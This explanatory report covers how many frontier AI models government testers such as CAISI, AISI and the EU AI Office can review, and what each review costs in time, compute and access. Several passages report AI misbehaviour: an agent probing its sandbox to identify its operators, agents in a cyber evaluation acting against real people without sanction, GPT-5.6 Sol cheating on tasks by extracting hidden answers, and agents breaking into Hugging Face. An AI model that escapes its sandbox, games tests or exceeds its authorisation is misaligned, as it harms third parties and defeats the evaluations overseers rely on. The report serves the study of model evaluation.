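# How many AI models government testers can review before release, and what happens when there are too many

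## What government testing before release is, and who does it

In a pre-deployment evaluation, someone other than the developer tests an AI model before its release. Governments began setting up offices for this work in 2023. The two main testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), in the British government. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that can also test models. All three deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

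### What the testers look for

Help with cyberattacks currently gets the most attention. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the main American policy on testing to that announcement. Evaluators want to know whether such a model can find a flaw, write the code that exploits it, and chain several flaws into a working attack.

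Evaluators have a similar question about biological and chemical weapons, which is whether the model gives real help to someone who would otherwise lack the skill. CAISI's mandate names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should focus on, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.)

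The British AI Security Institute studies a longer list of risks, including loss of control, which is the chance that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Its researchers test whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves without help, manipulate people, or otherwise evade attempts to control them. CAISI's mandate does not mention loss of control in American models, though the risks it lists are only examples.

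Evaluators need to test a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. When a model refuses to write an exploit, evaluators cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators use these versions to test what the model can do, and the public version to test how hard it is to get the model to do it. A thorough review needs both, but developers do not have to supply either.

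An evaluation of this kind produces findings, and a developer that gets alarming ones may fix the model, delay it, or release it anyway. An approval is a decision on which release depends, in law or in practice. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a similar licensing scheme for AI models. According to CSIS, the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea.

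### The American, British and European bodies

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Most writing about the office still calls it CAISI.

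CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, bringing the total to five developers. A spokesperson confirmed that the two older agreements were continuing in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. They also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, were not among the five.

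Besides testing, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It also assesses foreign models, usually after their release, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same office therefore tests American models and advocates for them abroad, which is a little awkward, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

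AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after launch, advises ministers and allied governments, and funds outside research on AI safety. Companies share models with it voluntarily, an arrangement that faltered in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new systems, apparently because the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A foreign government could apparently cut off and then restore AISI's access without any change in British law.

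The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its powers date from August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's guidance, developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Office can then ask for documents, evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Office to request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

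CAISI and AISI lack the European Commission's powers to act after an evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer mitigate a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The request is backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). However, the Act does not require developers to wait for the Office's verdict before launching a general-purpose model. These articles belong to its chapter on monitoring after a product reaches the market.

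### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its third section, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a second American testing channel alongside CAISI's agreements. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with several other offices.

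First, they were to build a classified benchmark to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The definition considers only cyber capability, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

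Second, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so officials could have more time before the public release if the launch is staged. But the order sets no minimum period and has no provision for extending the 30 days when a review runs late. CSIS notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

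The section closes by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which many in the industry had feared. A commentary in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without either a new law from Congress or an existing statute, which the order does not cite.

Critics have focused on what the order leaves open. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that there could be gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, which leaves the resources for the technical work unclear. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier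 AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which would take some extra time. The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

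### Who can stop a release

Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a release. They can report their findings to the developer and hope it acts on them. The NSA's director cannot stop a release under Executive Order 14409 either, because designating a model as covered only allows a review that the developer may decline. Of these bodies, only the European Commission has an explicit legal power to have a model restricted or taken off the market.

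The US government has other ways to control releases. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing in practice. If that is right, American releases do depend on a kind of approval, but it rests on export law and White House pressure. CAISI's testers may inform the decision without making it.

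Private reviewers have no such power, though their role is growing. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Throughput, depth and the binding constraint

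Testing AI models can be compared to inspecting cars. Suppose a garage has two mechanics who each work eight hours a day, for a total of 16 hours of labour. A quick check of lights and tyres takes one mechanic half an hour, and a full inspection on a lift takes four hours. The garage has enough labour for 32 quick checks or four full inspections a day.

Throughput is the number of reviews of a stated depth that a body completes in a given time, usually a year for AI testers. Depth is how much staff time, computing power and access go into one review, which determines how much the review could detect. A throughput figure means little unless the depth is also given. A garage that does 32 quick checks a day is no more productive than one that does four thorough ones, because the quick checks will miss faults such as a cracked axle.

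Now suppose the garage has only one lift. Each full inspection occupies the lift for four hours, so the limit falls to two a day, and half the mechanics' time is of no use for full inspections. In general, a body's throughput is the smallest of several quotients, one for each thing a review uses up:

throughput = the minimum of (staff hours available ÷ staff hours per review) and (computing power available ÷ computing power per review), and so on for any other resource.

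A second lift would double the number of full inspections, but a third mechanic would change nothing. The lift is the binding constraint, meaning it is the only limit that would improve the outcome if relaxed.

The main limit on the safety of released models may lie outside the testing process. If developers can decline testing, or release models that fail it, more testing capacity will produce more reports but possibly no fewer accidents.

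As AI releases multiply, the amount of oversight depends on how many models reviewers can handle. If a testing body gets twice as many models with the same staff, it has to spend half as long on each, skip some, or make developers wait, and an agreed 30-day window limits how long they can wait. In Europe, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead.

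Legal authority, access to models, independence or the validity of the tests may limit government testing more than the number of reviewers does. During the weeks when American developers were under pressure to keep new models from AISI, extra testers in London could not have examined a model that the institute did not have. A larger staff would not give CAISI the power to hold back a model that failed its tests. Validity could matter as much. CAISI has published research on models that cheat in evaluations, and running a test more often does not help if the model can cheat on it. Capacity is the main constraint on a particular body only if adding one reviewer, with no change in law or access, would change what happens to at least some models.

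## How many models arrive for review

The number of reviews testers would have to do each year depends mainly on what counts as a new model. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI previewed three models under the name GPT-5.6, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). In August it added GPT-5.6 Cyber, trained for security work. A reviewer could count these as one arrival or four. Across the industry, reasonable definitions give between about 15 and about 280 arrivals a year.

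### Counting by training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). It correlates roughly with what a model can do, and it is easier to measure than most other inputs. Regulators can set either an absolute or a relative threshold for it. An absolute threshold is a fixed number, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Commission says this figure is under review. A relative threshold changes as the field does, and might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far.

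Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would meet each kind of threshold up to 2028. They used a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. The database includes models that are, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

They began with the total compute that the industry would use for AI. The database suggested that this total would grow 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast suggested 3.4 times. They averaged the two, giving the lower figure three times the weight, and got about 4.1. They then assigned 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to training released models. The rest went to running models, research experiments and other uses. Next they spread the training compute over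 models of different sizes. In the past, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of it, and models in the next factor of ten down used about 9 percent. They filled each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
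| Total above 10^25 FLOP by end of year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by end of year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The uncertainty is large. For the end of 2028, the 90 percent interval is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. For the relative threshold, it is about 6 to 35 models a year.

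The number of new models matters more to reviewers than the running total. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. A body that reviewed all of them would need 50% more capacity in 2028 than in 2026. With the relative threshold, it would need about the same capacity every year.

The relative count stays flat because total compute cancels out. Call the year's training compute T, and let the largest run use a share s of it. Models within a factor of ten of that run use about 0.9T between them. If model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in this band is 0.39 times the size of the largest. So:

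number of models = 0.9T ÷ (0.39 × s × T) ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

The middle value of s in Kumar and Manning's forecast is about 16 percent, which gives about 15 models however large T becomes, as long as s stays the same. If more companies trained models at the frontier and the largest run fell to 5 percent of the total, the formula would give 46.

An absolute threshold catches more models each year because the frontier moves further above it. About 15 models fall within a factor of ten of the frontier, and the next factor of ten down also contains about 15, since those models share a tenth of the compute and are each a tenth of the size. When compute grows about fourfold a year, the gap between the frontier and the threshold widens by about 0.6 of a factor of ten. Each year's intake is therefore about nine models larger than the last (0.6 × 15), which is close to the increase of eight in Kumar and Manning's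 medians. The running total rises by more each year, although it grows more slowly than an exponential.

### Checking the forecast

Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90 percent interval. The test was fairly easy, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years and the intervals were wide. For 2021, the interval ran from 5 to 34 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19. The actual number was above the median in three of the four years, so 15 a year may be somewhat low.

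A better check is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops around the middle of 2025. It has 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch thinks are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. A straight line between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 34 models at mid-year, so the forecast was close at that point. However, Epoch marks ten of the 33 as speculative. It inferred the compute of many others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew.

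Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2026 can only be compared with another forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch's scenarios also differ widely on how many models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run by 2030, with projections of 3, 11 and 56.

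A relative threshold is also hard to apply because the regulator has to know the size of the largest training run. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If a developer has since trained a model with ten times as much compute without disclosing the amount, the correct cut-off is ten times higher than the public evidence suggests. The regulator would therefore need developers to report their compute.

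### What developers released in 2026

Both forecasts count training runs, but developers can turn one run into several products, so product lists give much higher numbers. For example, Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further.

The website endoflife.date, which tracks how long companies support their software, lists 38 models that OpenAI added to its programming interface between January 1 and November 26, 2026. Seventeen handle images or audio, and the other 21 are mainly text models, in seven numbered versions from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The list leaves out GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A tester worried about biological weapons would presumably want to review it early.

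Anthropic's *Release notes* list 13 models in 11 launch entries from February 5 to October 7. Some come in pairs. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use, with safeguards that send queries on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 went only to participants in a restricted programme called Project Glasswing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. If the two models in a pair are similar enough, testers might measure their abilities once, but they would still have to test each model's safeguards.

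Chinese developers release more flagship models than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 8 flagships from Anthropic, 6 from OpenAI and at least 28 from ten Chinese companies between January 1 and September 22. That is at least 42 in 265 days, or about 58 a year. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI usually tests foreign models after release, so they add to its work but usually not to its pre-deployment evaluations.

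The tally omits Google, Meta and xAI. Techzine reported that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out shortly before GPT-5.6 in July. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI released five models in three days, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which drew on CNBC. A university in Abu Dhabi released a family of open models on the third day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the rush partly to people returning from summer holidays. Releases come in clusters that a yearly average doesn't show.

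Reviewers could save a lot of work by skipping point versions such as GPT-6.1, but they could also miss important changes. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements, but says they took coding agents from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Users also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported data from the hosting company Vercel showing that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a body reviewed only major generations, then for much of the year its results would cover models that many customers had already stopped using.

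Even under European law, what counts as one model is open to argument. The AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for each general-purpose model. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were due, which makes 59 models. Google had published single documents covering whole model families, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate ones for models in the same family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Sol. That might be lawful if Sol is built on Luna without significant differences, but the lab plans to treat such cases as separate models. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

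### What multiplies the total

Developers change models after release, often under the same name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" appears once on the endoflife.date list, but the company updated the model behind it in June, August and October. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in place in May. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images. The fix improved their ability to operate a computer, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A reviewer who had tested the models before release would have had the same reason to rerun tests, at least those involving images or computer use.

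Specialised versions add to the number of models arriving for review, and some are riskier than the original. OpenAI sells its Cyber models to approved customers for tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission). Outsiders can also make specialised versions of open-weight models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* lists SWE-2.1, a coding model that the company Cognition trained on top of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast leaves out such modifications, which regulators might decide to cover. Nobody could review every fine-tuned copy of a popular open model, so any workable rule has to exclude most of them.

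New tools can also make an old model more capable. On August 19 Anthropic launched a tool for controlling a web browser and moved its tool for operating a computer out of testing. Both worked with five existing models, including Opus 4.8, which was 12 weeks old. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating a model as a systemic risk. If testers had to review a model again whenever it got a new tool, that launch would have led to five reviews.

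Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic figures cited by 新智元 suggest Claude could lead 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Reviewing a model before internal use would mostly make the review happen earlier. It would increase the number of reviews only if the developer never released that version, or if testers had to review the finished product too. There is no public count of internal models, so the rates below exclude them.

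### Three arrival rates

The low rate, about 15 models a year, comes from Kumar and Manning's relative threshold. A body could use such a threshold to select models for review, but this report uses it only to count them.

The middle rate is 70 models a year. This is the sum of the 58 flagships a year in 新智元's tally and 12 models from Google, Meta and xAI, assuming each releases four a year. Four is probably not too high, since Meta and xAI each released at least two between July and September.

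The high rate counts every separately named text model. On that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic release about 38 models a year, twice their 19 flagships. If the same ratio holds for all developers, the total is 140 models a year. Runeval's *Model Radar*, which follows six developers, had 12 release entries in the 30 days to October 13, or about 146 a year, though five of the 12 were for versions of one image model. The high rate also assumes that each of the 140 models needs a second review within the year because of an update or a new tool, which brings the total to 280 reviews.

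| Rate | Reviews a year | What counts as an arrival | Share from American developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 15 | A new training run within a factor of ten of the largest so far | No breakdown |
| Middle | 70 | A flagship release, including point versions, from the main American and Chinese developers | About 30 |
| High | 280 | Any separately named text model from the same developers, plus one repeat review of each after an update or new tool | About 125 |

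## What one evaluation takes in staff time, compute and access

Most of the pre-release evaluations with published dates lasted between three working days and three weeks. Staff often cost more than running the tests. At AISI's early-2026 prices, 1,000 attempts at hard hacking tasks would cost about $10,000, while the people who prepare the tests, get the best performance out of the model and interpret the results would probably cost several times as much. Testers also need access to the right version of the model, and a larger budget doesn't help if the developer withholds it.

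### From the access agreement to the first test

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has published a timeline of one evaluation. On November 4, 2025, it got access to an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model in development) of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The next day it got a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model any incentive to hide its abilities. OpenAI provided a newer checkpoint on November 7 and answered the most critical questions on November 10. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the newer checkpoint was the final one. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

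METR describes this as a two-week evaluation. But the warning about the bug came only two days before the draft, and METR collected most of the published results after that warning.

The access agreement covers which versions of the model the testers get and what they may publish. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). It also supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and its updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

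Testers then need a safe place to run the model, normally a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment that should stop the model from reaching anything outside it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. In a more serious failure that summer, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was involved, paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. On October 1 AISI described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. Setting up a secure test therefore takes more effort than it used to, and testers who do it badly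 may lose access to models.

Next, the testers choose their tests. AISI spent thousands of staff hours building its first suites, but testers can reuse most tests from one model to the next. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks. It had estimated how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by paying contractors to do them. From the results, it calculated that the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which means it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

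Old tests need maintenance, though. METR found seven broken or ambiguous tasks in its suite, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. It ran two of these, scoring them by hand, and the model failed all five attempts at each.

Testers also have to work out how to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. METR tried both its standard scaffold and OpenAI's Codex scaffold. With Codex, the estimated time horizon fell below an hour. The two sets of tasks did not match exactly, but a tester who had tried only Codex might have underestimated the model's time horizon by more than half.

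### From repeated runs to the report

Models don't respond the same way every time, so testers run each task repeatedly. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To bring that upper limit down to 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Such low success rates matter for dangerous abilities because an attacker who can try a few hundred times needs to succeed only once.

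Each run leaves a transcript of what the model wrote and did. One round of evaluations at AISI produces thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Testers need the transcripts to see why runs failed and whether the successes were genuine.

The results then need expert judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and more runs of the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

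Finally, the testers write a report and the developer checks it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### How long reviews last and how many people they need

Developers disclose some testing periods in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these periods with an AI model's help and checked some by hand.

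| Model | Release | Tester | Time reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window, with at least two to three days of simulated attacks |
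| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Many developers don't publish how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. The testing periods were well short of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. AISI had 15 percent of that time for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 include about 21 business days, so a developer that granted the full period would just meet the European figure.

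Team sizes are harder to find. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three METR researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). That comes to 18 staff days for seven questions agreed in advance. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks, or about 15 working days, attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Neither project was a pre-deployment evaluation, but both suggest that even a narrow investigation takes a few staff weeks. On a much larger scale, Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent tester, had more than 70 experts attack GPT-5 over several weeks.

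This report assumes that a fairly thorough review takes five people two weeks, or 50 staff days. Developers spend staff time too. METR thanked staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for substantial work on the process.

### How compute changes the result

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Testers cap the number of tokens a model may process in one attempt. If the model reaches the cap, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was making progress.

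In mid-2026 AISI raised this token budget in steps and recorded models' success rates at each step. It used several benchmarks, including its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, in which a model must break into a system or solve a similar security puzzle. *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of these tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

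The token budget also changed AISI's estimate of the time horizon. AISI defines this as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, a stricter definition than METR's. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the most capable models' horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. An official who saw only the 2-hour figure might reasonably conclude that a model could not do a full day's work for an attacker.

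Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

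The cost of finding a model's limits will probably keep rising for the same reason. AISI earlier estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. If testers keep adding tasks at the edge of what models can do, the tokens needed for each of those tasks will grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 each year. The growth could be faster still, because the 4.7-month estimate used a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and for models from the past year the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million. Lower token prices would offset some of the increase in cost.

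Larger compute budgets don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. Hacking usually allows such checks, so testers looking for cyber risks have the most reason to use large budgets.

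### What the runs cost

With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* from March 2026. The bill for 100 tasks, each run ten times, is then:

100 tasks × 10 runs × $10 = $10,000

The total would be just under $60,000 if every run cost as much as the most expensive one. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, paid up to $20 for most of its hard tasks and close to $100 for a few. Testing a second version of the model, such as one without safeguards, or starting again after a bug like the one in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would double the cost.

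These sums are small next to the wages. Assuming a staff day costs $800, 50 staff days cost $40,000, four times as much as the 1,000 runs. METR also gets some of its tokens free from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Costs could rise quickly, however. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a 25-fold increase in the budget, from 2 million to 50 million tokens, might raise a model's success rate from 5 to 30 percent. If the pattern held, adding another 25 percentage points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive runs cost up to $1.20 per million tokens, assuming they used the whole budget. At that price, one attempt would cost $1,500, and 1,000 attempts would cost $1.5 million.

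Some evaluations already use budgets of this size. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used as many as a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

### Stopping tests early

Testers can save compute by stopping a test once the answer is clear. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool for doing this. AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives two reasons for building it: evaluations are getting longer and more expensive, and rapid model releases leave less time for them.

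The tool uses credible intervals. A 97 percent credible interval is a range that has a 97 percent probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model. For example, after several runs, a tester might conclude that there is a 97 percent probability that a model's success rate lies between 40 and 48 percent.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the method in detail. It works like this:

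1. The tester shuffles the tasks, so that the early ones are not all easy or all hard, and starts running them.
2. The tool keeps a credible interval for each task, based on repeated attempts at it, and another for the whole group of tasks. The group estimate combines information across tasks but allows some to be harder than others.
3. Under the precision rule, testing of a task or group stops when its interval is narrow enough. In AISI's tests this meant 5 percentage points wide, or 2.5 points either side of the middle.
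4. Under the stabilisation rule, testing also stops if the interval has almost ceased to shrink. The tool fits a line through the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, a safeguard makes both rules five times stricter.
6. If neither rule applies, the tests run to the end as planned.

A simplified calculation shows why the safeguard is needed. Suppose every run has the same chance of success, the tester has no prior information about that chance, and every run so far has failed. The interval then narrows to 5 percentage points after about 70 runs. But a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of failing all 70, so the tester could easily miss a real ability. The safeguard requires the interval to narrow to 1 point, which takes about 350 runs and reduces the chance of missing the ability to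 3 percent.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Nearly all had 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 runs. He let every run finish and recorded when optstop would have stopped, to compare the early scores with the full ones. The tool would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. For pass/fail scoring, which is common in cyber tests, it would have skipped 59 to 84 percent of the runs.

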